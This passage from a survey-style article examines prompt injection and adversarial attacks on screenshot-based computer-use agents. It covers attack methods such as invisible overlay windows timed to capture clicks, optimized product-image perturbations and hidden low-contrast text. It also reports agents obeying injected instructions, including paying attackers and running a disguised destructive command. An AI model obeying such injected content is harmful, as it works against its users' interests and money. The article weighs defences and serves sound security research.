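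Both studies tried checking the screen again just before the click. Xu's check compared a fresh screenshot with the old one and looked for new windows. It stopped all but one of the attacks that used a visible window, but almost none that used the invisible layer, which changes no pixels. Jiang and colleagues monitored the DOM and the page layout instead. Their check stopped the attack in all 14 cases on the one agent they equipped with it, and cut the vulnerable period from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. But it may interrupt the agent when a harmless advertisement refreshes, and it can't detect a window that another program opens over the browser. An agent that checks only pixels or only page structure can therefore miss a change that the other check would detect.

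### A picture that changes the agent's choice

An attacker can also cause a grounding error on a page that never changes, as Han and colleagues did in October 2026 with adversarial perturbations to an image. The attacker might be a seller who supplies one product photograph. They prepare the image with full access to the agent's code and model weights, but during the attack they control only the finished image. They can't add text or edit the page, and they don't know the user's exact request or where the image will appear.

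The agents in this study choose from a list of labelled elements and reply with a command such as "click 3". The same label can refer to a different product each time the page loads, so an image that always produced "click 3" would often select the wrong item. Han and colleagues therefore updated the target label each time they rearranged the page during optimization. They also identified which words of the model's reply the harness uses to carry out the click and optimized only those. This shortened the target from an average of 88 tokens to about 10 and raised the average success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 percent.

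The test had 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 real websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and the rest were in VisualWebArena's shop. On the real sites, the researchers replaced the picture only in their own browser, so no other visitor saw it. They used only tasks that the agent had completed on the original page by choosing a different item, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice.

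With SeeAct, the browser clicked the attacker's item in 90.0 percent of tasks, and the agent completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9 percent. Another 265 runs failed after the click, usually because of a login page, a pop-up or a loading error. The agent itself went off course in only 25 of them. In the *AgentHijack* tests, by contrast, most of the attacks that produced the target text never changed the machine. The difference makes sense, because an agent can buy the wrong guitar with the same steps it would use to buy the right one, but it has to abandon its task to copy a private key.

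The main results come from page arrangements also used during optimization. On new arrangements, the attack's success rate with SeeAct fell by about 2 to 8 percentage points. The picture's size made a bigger difference. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 62.8 percent of the time when the picture filled 2 percent of the screenshot and 97.4 percent of the time when it filled 10 percent.

The six models, all old and mostly small, were two versions of LLaVA, MiniCPM-o, Phi-3 Vision, Qwen2-VL and CogVLM. Images computed on one model succeeded 81 to 94 percent of the time on closely related models but 5 to 24 percent of the time on models from other families. We can therefore infer little from the study about commercial models with secret weights. The study didn't test agents that click by coordinates, so it doesn't show whether they are easier or harder to mislead in this way.

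### What better grounding would fix

Better grounding mainly prevents accidents. A model that located every element perfectly would still choose the reset button in the swapped screenshot, and would still click on a window that appeared after the screenshot was taken. Precision can even help the attacker. Xu's hidden window captured every click from Claude because Claude kept aiming at nearly the same point. Faster models shorten the time available for such an attack, but a harness that runs several actions from one screenshot lengthens it.

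A high score on ordinary screenshots does not show that a model can resist adversarial images. The agents that Han and colleagues attacked had all completed the same tasks with the original pictures. But accuracy makes attacks easier to notice. When an agent rarely misses, a click on the wrong button is a reason to investigate, so the argument that an attack would blend in with routine errors is much weaker.

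Agents that read the DOM can make equivalent mistakes. In the *EIA* tests, for example, SeeAct read the screenshot correctly, but the HTML led it to use an invisible form field. An element reference also doesn't protect the agent if the price beside a "Buy" button changes while the button stays the same.

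## Which defences carry over from text to images

Whether a defence designed for text also works on screenshots depends mainly on what it needs as input.

| Defence | What it needs | Whether a screenshot supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or worked examples in the prompt | Room in the developer's instructions | Not required |
| Markers around untrusted words | Those words as a string | No, the harness can label only the whole image |
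| Text filter | Text | Only after software extracts it |
| Compression or resizing | Pixels | Yes |
| Image detector | Pixels | Yes |
| Check on each click | The click target and the agent's stated reason | The target, if the screenshot is genuine |
| Limits on permissions | The action the agent requests | Not required, unless the action is a click whose effect depends on the screen |

### Warnings and worked examples

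A warning is the easiest defence to carry over to images, since the developer writes it as text whatever the agent is looking at. *Repeat-After-Me* tested defences one at a time against images optimized to trigger a tool call, without revising the images to get around them. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
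| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

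Although the warning about tools included an example of the kind of phrase the attack relies on, GPT-5.5 still made the attacker's call in 46 of 100 cases, compared with 47 without the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 85 to 18. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were equally vulnerable without a defence, so a developer could not have predicted from those rates which model would benefit from the warning.

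The defence may account for only part of each drop in attack success. Just moving finished injections to a different document and question cut their success by about a third on GPT-5.5 and Gemini. On Gemini, compression and resizing cut success by no more than that, but both warnings cut it much further, so they probably had a real effect. An attacker who knew about a warning could repeat the search for an injection with the warning in place, and Nasr and colleagues broke similar text defences that way.

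*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) compared plain warnings with worked examples. Each example pairs a screenshot and a task with a good response, which lists anything risky or distracting on the screen before choosing an action. Against pop-ups, an agent using GPT-4o failed in 58.3 percent of cases with no defence, 53.8 percent with a warning and 5.1 percent with examples.

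The examples also helped against the invisible form fields from *EIA*, which reach the agent through HTML. Across three versions of that attack, about 42 percent of attempts succeeded with no defence, 43 to 53 percent with a warning and 4 to 17 percent with examples. The examples therefore worked in both text and images. On pop-ups, they worked about as well with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all three that were tested.

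Pop-ups succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases when the agent looked for risks before planning its action, and in 5.7 percent when it planned first and looked for risks afterwards. In one failure, the agent chose to click the pop-up, noted that it was unusual, and then justified the click anyway.

These low rates come from fixed attacks that resembled the examples. Pop-up attacks succeeded 6.4 percent of the time when the examples showed a different visual style or trick, compared with 0.3 percent when the examples closely matched the attack. In the *EIA* tests, Yang and colleagues also counted a refusal to act as correct, because the agent had no reliable way to tell the real field from the false one. Refusing protects the user's data, but it lets an attacker stop the task.

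### Extracting the text first

A harness has to turn a screenshot back into text before it can apply a text filter. *Repeat-After-Me* tested a defence in which GPT-5-mini extracted the text from each image and left out anything that looked like an injection. The agent then received the cleaned text alongside the original image. The attack still worked in 19 to 46 percent of cases, probably because the image still contained the injection.

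Giving the agent all the extracted text, including the planted command, worked better when a statement before and after the text labelled it as untrusted. Attack success fell to 21 percent on GPT-5.5, 6 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This seems to conflict with *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, where plain transcripts made Qwen obey planted commands far more often than images did, but those transcripts had no label and replaced the image instead of accompanying it. The label may both warn the agent and show it exactly which words to ignore. Testing the same label without the transcript would show how much the transcript adds.

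Text detectors catch fewer attacks when they read the text of a whole screen than when they read the planted passage alone. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on the planted passages from earlier attacks on browser agents. Du and colleagues later ran the same detectors on text extracted from screenshots of those attacks. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction, detected 92 percent of the *EIA* passages on their own and 39 percent in the extracted text. Its detection rates for planted forum and code-site posts were 61 and 38 percent. DataSentinel's detection rate on *EIA* fell from 98 to 2 percent.

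Du and colleagues attribute the poor results to the many attacks that contain no explicit instruction. That can't account for these cases, because the detectors had recognized the same kind of passage on its own. A planted sentence may be harder to spot among the other text on a page, or the extraction software may have missed it, since *EIA* makes its text very faint. Extraction can also be far too slow to run between clicks. DeepSeek-OCR took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot, though ordinary OCR software took less than 2 seconds.

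### Compression and resizing

Compression and resizing are meant to damage the attacker's message before it reaches the model. Halving an image's resolution and then enlarging it again cut the success rate of the *Repeat-After-Me* attack to 4 percent on GPT-5.5, but only to 57 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tiny type had a similarly uneven effect on the two models.

The attacker can respond by writing in larger letters, while the user's small text stays blurred and the agent's clicks may become less accurate. *Repeat-After-Me* measured only attack success under these defences, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost on the user's questions.

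Compressing or resizing an image should also break many adversarial perturbations, unless the attacker includes those steps in the optimization. Wang and colleagues included a monitor's colour conversion in theirs.

### Text and image detectors on the same attacks

*WAInjectBench* allows an unusually direct comparison because its best text detector and its best image detector both prompt GPT-4o to judge whether the content is malicious. The benchmark has 991 planted passages and 2,707 ordinary ones, as well as 2,022 attacked images and 948 ordinary ones. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

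| Attack | Detected from text | Detected from screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 1% | 75% |
| Forum or code-site post | 61% | 93% |
| VPI-Bench attacks | 96% on web pages, 55% in emails and messages | 94% |
| *EIA* form field with a written instruction | 92% | 78% |
| Altered product photograph | 40% if its caption contains an instruction, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| WebInject pixel changes | No text to read | 0% |
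| Ordinary content wrongly flagged | 0.1% of passages | 0.3% of screenshots |

The image detector did better than the text detectors on pop-ups and posts. Liu and colleagues think this is because these attacks visibly change the page, while extra text around the pop-up's instruction hid it from the text detectors. The *EIA* fields imitate the page's design, which helps them get past a detector that judges by appearance. Neither approach could detect altered pixels, though a captioner sometimes turned the altered photograph into a written instruction that the text detectors could find.

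False-alarm rates for text and image detectors are not directly comparable, because text detectors judge one passage at a time and image detectors judge a whole screenshot. A false alarm on any passage is enough to block the page, and pages of comments in the benchmark averaged 6.7 passages. When Liu and colleagues combined five text detectors and accepted an alarm from any of them, they wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of ordinary comments, or about 15.5 percent of pages if errors are independent. A similar combination of five image detectors flagged 16.8 percent of ordinary screenshots, so text detectors have almost no advantage when both rates are measured per page.

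The text detector, PromptArmor, also depended heavily on the attacker's phrasing. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the planted posts to achieve the same goal without an explicit instruction, its detection rate fell from 70 to 36 percent. (In the main test, it had detected 61 percent of the original posts.) They did not run a similar test on the image detectors. A simple text classifier trained on planted posts from one attack caught 90 percent of that attack's other posts but none from any other attack.

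JailGuard uses a method from research on adversarial images. It makes several altered copies of a picture, asks a model to describe each one, and flags the picture if the descriptions differ too much. It flagged 5.4 percent of the WebInject screenshots and 5.0 percent of ordinary screenshots, so it could hardly tell them apart. One likely reason is that JailGuard used MiniGPT-4, while the attackers had optimized their perturbations against a different model, and perturbations rarely transfer between models.

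### A faster detector for screenshots

Asking a large model to inspect every screenshot is slow, so Du and colleagues built SnapGuard from simple image statistics and ordinary OCR. Its visual part measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, *g*, and computes the variance over the whole screenshot:

*φ* = mean(*g*²) − (mean(*g*))²

*φ* is higher for detailed pages than for plain ones. Du and colleagues expect attacks to make a page look smoother, so SnapGuard flags unusually low values. Its text part reads the screenshot both as it is and inverted, to reveal faint text, and looks for requests for clicks, passwords or a change of task.

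SnapGuard detected an average of 66 percent of attacks across eight groups, and GPT-4o detected 55 percent. SnapGuard was also faster, taking 1.8 seconds per image compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. But it wrongly flagged 14 percent of ordinary screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged almost none. If false alarms were independent, an agent that took 20 ordinary screenshots would trigger at least one 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.86²⁰). Screenshots from one task often look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a harness that stopped at every alarm would still interrupt many legitimate tasks.

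SnapGuard detected 53 percent of the WebInject screenshots, while GPT-4o detected none. SnapGuard may have been responding to the plainness of the pages instead of the attack. The WebInject screenshots in *WAInjectBench* lack the numbered boxes around clickable elements that appear in most of the other attacked screenshots and half the ordinary ones. Those boxes add sharp edges, which could raise *φ*. Measuring the same page with and without the attack would settle the matter. An attacker who controls the page could try to avoid detection by adding a detailed picture.

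### Checking the target and the reason

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu and colleagues propose a guardrail that checks each click just before the harness carries it out, to catch clicks on the wrong button. The guardrail runs outside the agent and receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's stated reason for the click.

A small model converts a picture of the click target into a vector and compares it with two sets of stored examples, *R* for restricted controls and *P* for permitted ones. The target fails the check if its closest match is restricted:

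max sim(*v*, *R*) > max sim(*v*, *P*)

where *v* is the vector and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The guardrail compares the agent's reason with written examples in the same way, and blocks the click if either check fails. The whole process takes about 14 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues tested the guardrail on 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct click and three wrong ones for each. The best version blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks but also 11.2 percent of the correct ones. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would block at least one click in about nine out of ten tasks made up of 20 correct clicks.

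The two checks find different problems. In 20 cases with plain grey buttons such as "Send", the picture check caught none of the dangerous clicks and the reason check caught all of them. But the dangerous reasons in that test openly described harm, such as sending stolen access keys. A deceived agent would usually believe it was doing the user's work and give an innocent reason. For example, an agent tricked by the swapped buttons would write that it was acknowledging an alert. The picture check could then stop the click only if the guardrail took its own screenshot, because a compromised runtime could pass it the altered image.

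Each organization would also need to collect its own examples. When Liu and colleagues compared instructions for computer use agents with others from the same collection, the method missed 4 of 99 harmful instructions and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 ordinary ones. When the examples came from *InjecAgent* instead, it flagged every ordinary instruction. Because the guardrail checks single clicks, it can't assess text the agent types or detect harm from several steps that are each harmless. Liu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who tries to fool the comparison.

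### Limits on permissions and user confirmation

Permission limits carry over best when the harness can enforce them without interpreting the screen. A browser harness can read the current page's address and detect when the agent starts an upload, regardless of whether text in the HTML or an image prompted it. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* describes such controls for OpenAI's model. Administrators can restrict the agent's websites, desktop programs, uploads and downloads, and can decide when a person must approve an action.

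A list of approved websites stops an agent from following a link to an attacker's page, but it doesn't protect the agent from a review that an attacker has planted on an approved shopping site. Rules about individual clicks are harder to enforce. In a browser, the harness can often check the page's structure to find out what a button does, but many desktop programs don't expose an equivalent structure.

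User confirmation also works the same way for both channels, provided the user sees what the action will actually do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, lists confirmation before critical actions among its protections. But if a deceived agent writes the confirmation message, it may ask the user to approve something other than what the click will do. The harness can reduce this risk by showing the actual recipient, amount or web address. People may still approve harmful actions that look routine, as most participants in the privacy-policy study did.

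There is little public evidence on how much such outside checks help against injections. The consultancy Tenten reports a related OpenAI test that measured unintended behaviour by computer use agents, whatever the cause. A safeguard called Auto-Review cut the rate from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The reduction was smaller for Astra, the stronger model, because its rate was already low without the safeguard.

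### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish some of their injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports results separately for coding, computer use and browser use. These categories describe where the agent works and don't separate attacks carried in text from attacks carried in images. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, gives Claude both page text and screenshots.

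| Claude model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | 0.4% |
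| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's page on browser defences. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. An earlier set of safeguards had lowered the attack success rate only to 7.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from newer protections around the same model.

VentureBeat contrasts repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 in a computer use test with a coding test in which all 200 attempts failed. The tests differed in the agent's tasks and tools as well as in the use of screenshots, so the contrast doesn't show that screenshots caused the difference in results. If each attempt on the computer use test had the same independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. In fact, at least one succeeded in only 78.6 percent of cases, and all 200 failed in the rest.

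*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that a single prompt injection attempt against the model in computer use succeeds about 0.4 percent of the time, roughly one fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's computer use tool works only through screenshots, so of these results, this one comes closest to measuring attacks through images. Evidently, an agent can become much harder to mislead while still relying on screenshots.

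In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic says that prompt injection resistance improved more than any other part of agent safety, in coding, computer use and browser use alike. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2 percent. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic released newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

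OpenAI instead divides its results by where the attack came from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. For Google's models, the summary of the Mythos Preview card gives results from a general benchmark of 14 models. Within 100 attempts, attackers succeeded in 75.6 percent of cases against one Gemini model and 4.8 percent against Mythos Preview. None of these figures separates instructions that arrived as text from those that arrived as pixels, so a developer can't use them to decide which channel needs more protection.

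## Why vision has received less security attention

Most complaints that security researchers have neglected vision come from people who build visual attacks. Cao and colleagues criticize earlier work for relying too heavily on text attacks, but they support this with three papers from 2024, including *EIA* and *AgentDojo*, which is too few to show a pattern. They repeated the claim when they presented VPI-Bench at a machine learning conference in 2026, without adding a count of earlier studies. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues write that text injection has been studied in depth and that visual injection is less well understood. Both groups had a reason to present the area as neglected, since that makes their own work look more important.

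### How large the gap is

The best available count comes from *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which collected 274 papers on attacking agents, defending them and using them for security work. It recorded the kinds of data that agents handled in 272 of those papers. Text appears in 267, computer code in 158 and images in 43 (about 16 percent). Only five papers involve no text, so at least 38 of the 43 image papers also involve text.

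The 16 percent only roughly measures how much attention attacks through images have received. A study that attacks an agent through HTML can count as an image paper if the agent also takes screenshots, which makes the figure too high. But many of the papers are about agents that read system logs or look for software flaws, tasks where images have little use. Leaving those papers out would probably raise the share.

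A narrower count in the same survey covers 74 papers on attacks, some of which used several routes. In 42 (57 percent), the attack came through the user's message or the system prompt. In 24 it came through a tool's response, and in 20 through what the agent observed in its environment. The last group combines screenshots with the DOM and files, so the number of attacks through screenshots is unknown.

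Even careful reviewers find mixed cases hard to classify. Shahriar and colleagues list several attacks on an agent's view of the interface and say that none of them arrive as text, but one of them, the trigger computed by Johnson and colleagues, is a string of tokens in the accessibility tree. Their survey also gives no breakdown by year and leaves out companies' unpublished testing.

Other large reviews don't record the input channel. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies 37 prompt injection attack papers found by October 2025. It labels three of them "vision", but the label means that people can't see the planted text, and two of the three are about AI systems that review documents. The search terms were "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks", so the review may have missed papers that use the vocabulary of adversarial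 images.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways in which prompt injections differ, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it changes the agent's memory. The list omits the channel through which the model receives the instruction. By the paper's rule, a property belongs on the list if changing it affects which defences work. The input channel appears to meet that test, since a text filter can't read a screenshot.

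The same paper reviews nine prompt injection benchmarks. Going by its descriptions, only WASP, StepJack and part of IPIArena involve agents that operate a graphical interface. WASP doesn't fully isolate the image channel, because it includes a version with the main instruction hidden in the DOM. Chang and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks for variety, so three out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field.

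Research on agent security has therefore clearly focused more on text than on vision. How much more is uncertain, because none of these reviews separates attacks delivered through images from other attacks on agents that use images.

### Many studies of images, few of agents

Vision looks much less neglected outside research on agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists three 2023 papers on jailbreaks that use images, from the same year Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection. The literature has since grown enough to have its own surveys, such as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which uses images to extract a system's stored documents, expressly doesn't claim injection through images as a new idea.

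Researchers have several benchmarks for image jailbreaks but have not settled on a common one. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) names four for vision-language models and says that each covers a different part of the subject. Text jailbreaks have widely used benchmarks, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which make results easier to compare.

Some of the research on images is about text. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) separates jailbreaks in which the picture only contains text for the model to read from those in which the model has to understand the picture itself, such as a wiring diagram. Counting studies of the first kind as research on vision overstates how much people have studied the risks of visual understanding.

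Even fewer studies test attacks while the model is working on a real task for the user. *Repeat-After-Me* cites 21 earlier papers on attacks against vision-language models. In 13 of them, the user's request was missing, generic or under the attacker's control. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, hides instructions in natural images but gives the model no other task. Such tests can show that a model reads and follows words in a picture, but not that it would abandon a user's request to do so.

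Only eight of the 21 papers compared in *Repeat-After-Me* gave the model a realistic task from the user. According to its descriptions, three of those eight tested agents that operate a browser or desktop: the pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, the altered product photographs of Wu and colleagues, and VPI-Bench. Chen, Tsai and colleagues chose these papers to show what their own attack adds, and did not include WebInject or the patches of Aichberger and colleagues. A fuller list would contain more than three agent studies, but it would probably still show far more attacks on models that answer questions about pictures than on agents that can spend money or delete files.

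Few of these studies compare images with text. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed rendering text as images as a defence, note that earlier work on images mainly showed that a malicious picture can break a model's security. That work did not establish whether the same words would have been a more effective attack as text.

Visual attacks on working agents have become more common since 2024, when the main examples were the pop-ups and altered product photographs. WebInject, VPI-Bench and Aichberger and colleagues' patches followed in 2025. In 2026, Liu and colleagues published *AgentHijack*, and other groups altered phone screenshots and product images. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds distracting elements to the interface, and *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests whether forged warnings and permission dialogs can override the user's task. Research on text attacks also grew quickly over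 this period, so these examples don't show that vision's share of the work has risen.

### Early agents and convenient tests

One explanation, from Cao and colleagues, is that earlier researchers attacked agents that parsed HTML or the DOM. The early focus on text was reasonable, because few people could have tested an attack on a screenshot agent when that work began in early 2023. The explanation is weaker from 2024, when research agents such as SeeAct and WebVoyager were already reading screenshots.

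Convenience probably also played a part. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that so many attacks come through the user's message because testing them this way requires no tools, stored memory or second agent. They compare chat with the other parts of an agent, so extending their explanation to text and screenshots is an inference.

The inference is plausible because live desktop tests are hard to build and score. VPI-Bench, for example, needed replica websites, a machine with realistic files and language models as judges, whereas a simple program can score the attacks in *AgentDojo*. Shahriar and colleagues describe OS-Harm as the main safety test for agents that operate a whole desktop. It has 150 tasks, and its automated judge agreed with human labels at F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

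RedTeamCUA, another test, identifies two further problems with OS-Harm. The same injection that misleads the agent can also mislead the language model that judges it, so the scores become less reliable as attacks improve. OS-Harm also gives agents unrestricted access to the web during attacks, which risks harm to real sites and people.

Some researchers have limited their visual tests for reasons of scope. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 264 attacks on web agents and includes a visual attack only as an "existence proof". The researchers say a full study would need a separate benchmark that varies the type of manipulation, the product and the agent.

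The cost of testing is a poor justification for the remaining gap, because it is unrelated to how dangerous an attack is. Cost also explains the shortage of live desktop tests better than the shortage of image tests in general. Guo and colleagues, for example, tested phone agents on altered screenshots without running any live apps.

### Text attacks that already worked

The success of text attacks probably influenced what researchers chose to study, though no source gives it as a reason for neglecting vision. If a sentence in a product review can redirect an agent, an attacker has little need for a picture. Defenders also had plenty left to do with text, since Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the defences they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that the same instruction usually works better as text, which gives people with limited time another reason to start with text.

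This is a good reason to put text first for agents that read text. But doing so doesn't help an agent that works only from screenshots, and the reason doesn't apply to a seller who can upload a photograph but can't change the words on the page. The advantage of text is also less general than the averages suggest. Liu and colleagues tested documents turned into images with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model since replaced by stronger ones. For format and replace commands, the model was significantly less likely to follow the image version than the text version only when the command asked for a random string. A developer who tested those commands with other targets could have found no clear difference between text and images.

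Another possible explanation is that visual attacks often failed on leading models. *Repeat-After-Me* documents such failures, but the idea that they discouraged researchers is an inference, and the dates are evidence against it. Wu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and the developers of CoTTA had all reported successful attacks on commercial models. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not report their poor results with these methods until 2026. Before then, anyone who read the original papers would have thought that visual attacks worked.

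Early attacks may also have been weak because few people had worked on them, which makes the explanation partly circular. Even if researchers had known that these attacks failed, they would have had little reason to worry less, because adaptive attacks had already overturned similar results for text. Adaptive attacks later did the same for images.

### Secret weights

Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, but this seldom hinders text-based attacks. In the review by Wang and colleagues, 28 of the 37 prompt injection papers describe attacks that need no access to the model's internals. Adversarial image perturbations usually need that access and rarely transfer between models, so researchers have had no dependable way to test them on the best commercial agents.

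This seems to have affected which models researchers attacked more than whether they studied images. In *MIRAGE*, a study of web agents (unrelated to the phone study of the same name), Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) imagine an advertiser who controls one fixed area of a trusted page. They use the model's gradients to compute a natural-looking picture for that area, so they test only open models. They defend this choice by arguing that many users will run agents on open models to avoid the fees for commercial ones.

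Perturbations are less of a concern for commercial agents, whose weights are secret. Open models still need attention, and so do readable instructions on the screen, such as the pop-ups that Zhang, Yu and Yang tested on commercial models in 2024.

### Mistakes that counted as poor performance

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu et al.) argues that researchers have treated misread screens as a performance problem. A typical test records whether the agent finished its task, and a click on the wrong button lowers its score just as a bad plan would. If researchers see a wrong click only as a sign of a weak model, they will expect better models to fix it and have no reason to study how an attacker could cause it.

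Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents*, one of the main surveys of the field, which covers 124 papers selected from more than 700. They class grounding difficulties, hallucinations and slow responses as internal weaknesses of the agent, and adversarial attacks and prompt injection as external threats. They say in the introduction that attackers can exploit grounding errors, but their classification doesn't link those errors to attacks.

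Part of the apparent gap may come from how research is labeled. Many people have worked on grounding, and their results affect security, but a search for security papers would miss them. However, ordinary grounding tests involve no attacker, so it was an oversight to treat grounding errors only as poor performance, especially once agents could make purchases and change accounts.

### Attacks in the wild

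Reports of real attacks also tend to involve text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found and reported in July 2026. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions for AI agents in the pages. They used styling to move the instructions off the screen, or put them in structured data that programs read but browsers don't display.

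One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attackers in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 language models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

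An agent that received only a screenshot would not have received the hidden instructions in either campaign. The campaigns make sense as attacks on coding assistants and search agents, which mostly read page text. They are a reason to give those agents better protection against text attacks, but two campaigns are too few to estimate what share of all attacks use images.

Investigators' search methods also find text attacks more easily than visual ones. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues, for example, could not detect words inside a picture. A similar search for images would have to extract the text from billions of pictures, and it would still miss adversarial perturbations. The absence of visual attacks from such reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

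Demonstrations by security researchers are more varied, though they don't show what criminals do. One of the six that Chang and colleagues analyse targeted Anthropic's computer use agent. The user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF that an attacker had altered. Claude refused a plainly destructive command but decoded and ran a disguised version. A screenshot agent can come across such a document in ordinary office work, without visiting a suspicious website.

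### What changes when agents rely on screenshots

Agents differ in how far they have moved from text to screenshots. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes designs that use structured text, screenshots or both, and vendors' browser tools have partly returned to text. The shift to screenshots has gone furthest on desktops and phones. *PriMobiBench* (2026) reports that most phone agents now use screenshots as their main source of information.

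Even there, some agents still use text. Seven of the agents that *PriMobiBench* compares take screenshots, and four of those also read the accessibility tree. Those four completed 76.7 to 84.5 percent of tasks on AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone use, while the three that use only screenshots completed 66.4 to 75.0 percent. The agents run on different models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GUI-Owl, so the extra text may not be the cause of the difference. But such results give developers a reason to keep using both screenshots and text.

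Two of the reasonable explanations don't hold for an agent that uses only screenshots. Such an agent doesn't receive the page as text, and the success of attacks through HTML is little evidence of how safe it is. Real attackers would probably also put instructions on the screen instead of in the page's code.

A screenshot can contain misleading content that the user can't see. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built such content into phone apps, using text with very low contrast and parts of the display that a screenshot captures but certain phones hide from the user. They tested five agent frameworks and three underlying models on 546 tasks in 13 apps. On average, the agents chose the attacker's false control in 77.4 percent of tests on fixed observations and 67.2 percent of tests in running apps.

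The attacker in that study has to get the altered app onto the user's phone. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) had argued that this was a serious obstacle because such apps would struggle to pass a security review and agents would rarely encounter them. It gave this as a reason attacks on web agents don't carry over easily to phones, where it found little research. The content Li and colleagues add is always the same and doesn't try to detect an agent, which might make it less suspicious to a reviewer, but they don't report trying to get an app through a real review.

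Developers of agents that read both text and screenshots still have good reason to prioritize defenses against text attacks, which are easy to carry out and already in use. But GPT-5.5's results in the OpenClaw simulation showed that passing a text security test is not enough to show that such an agent is secure.
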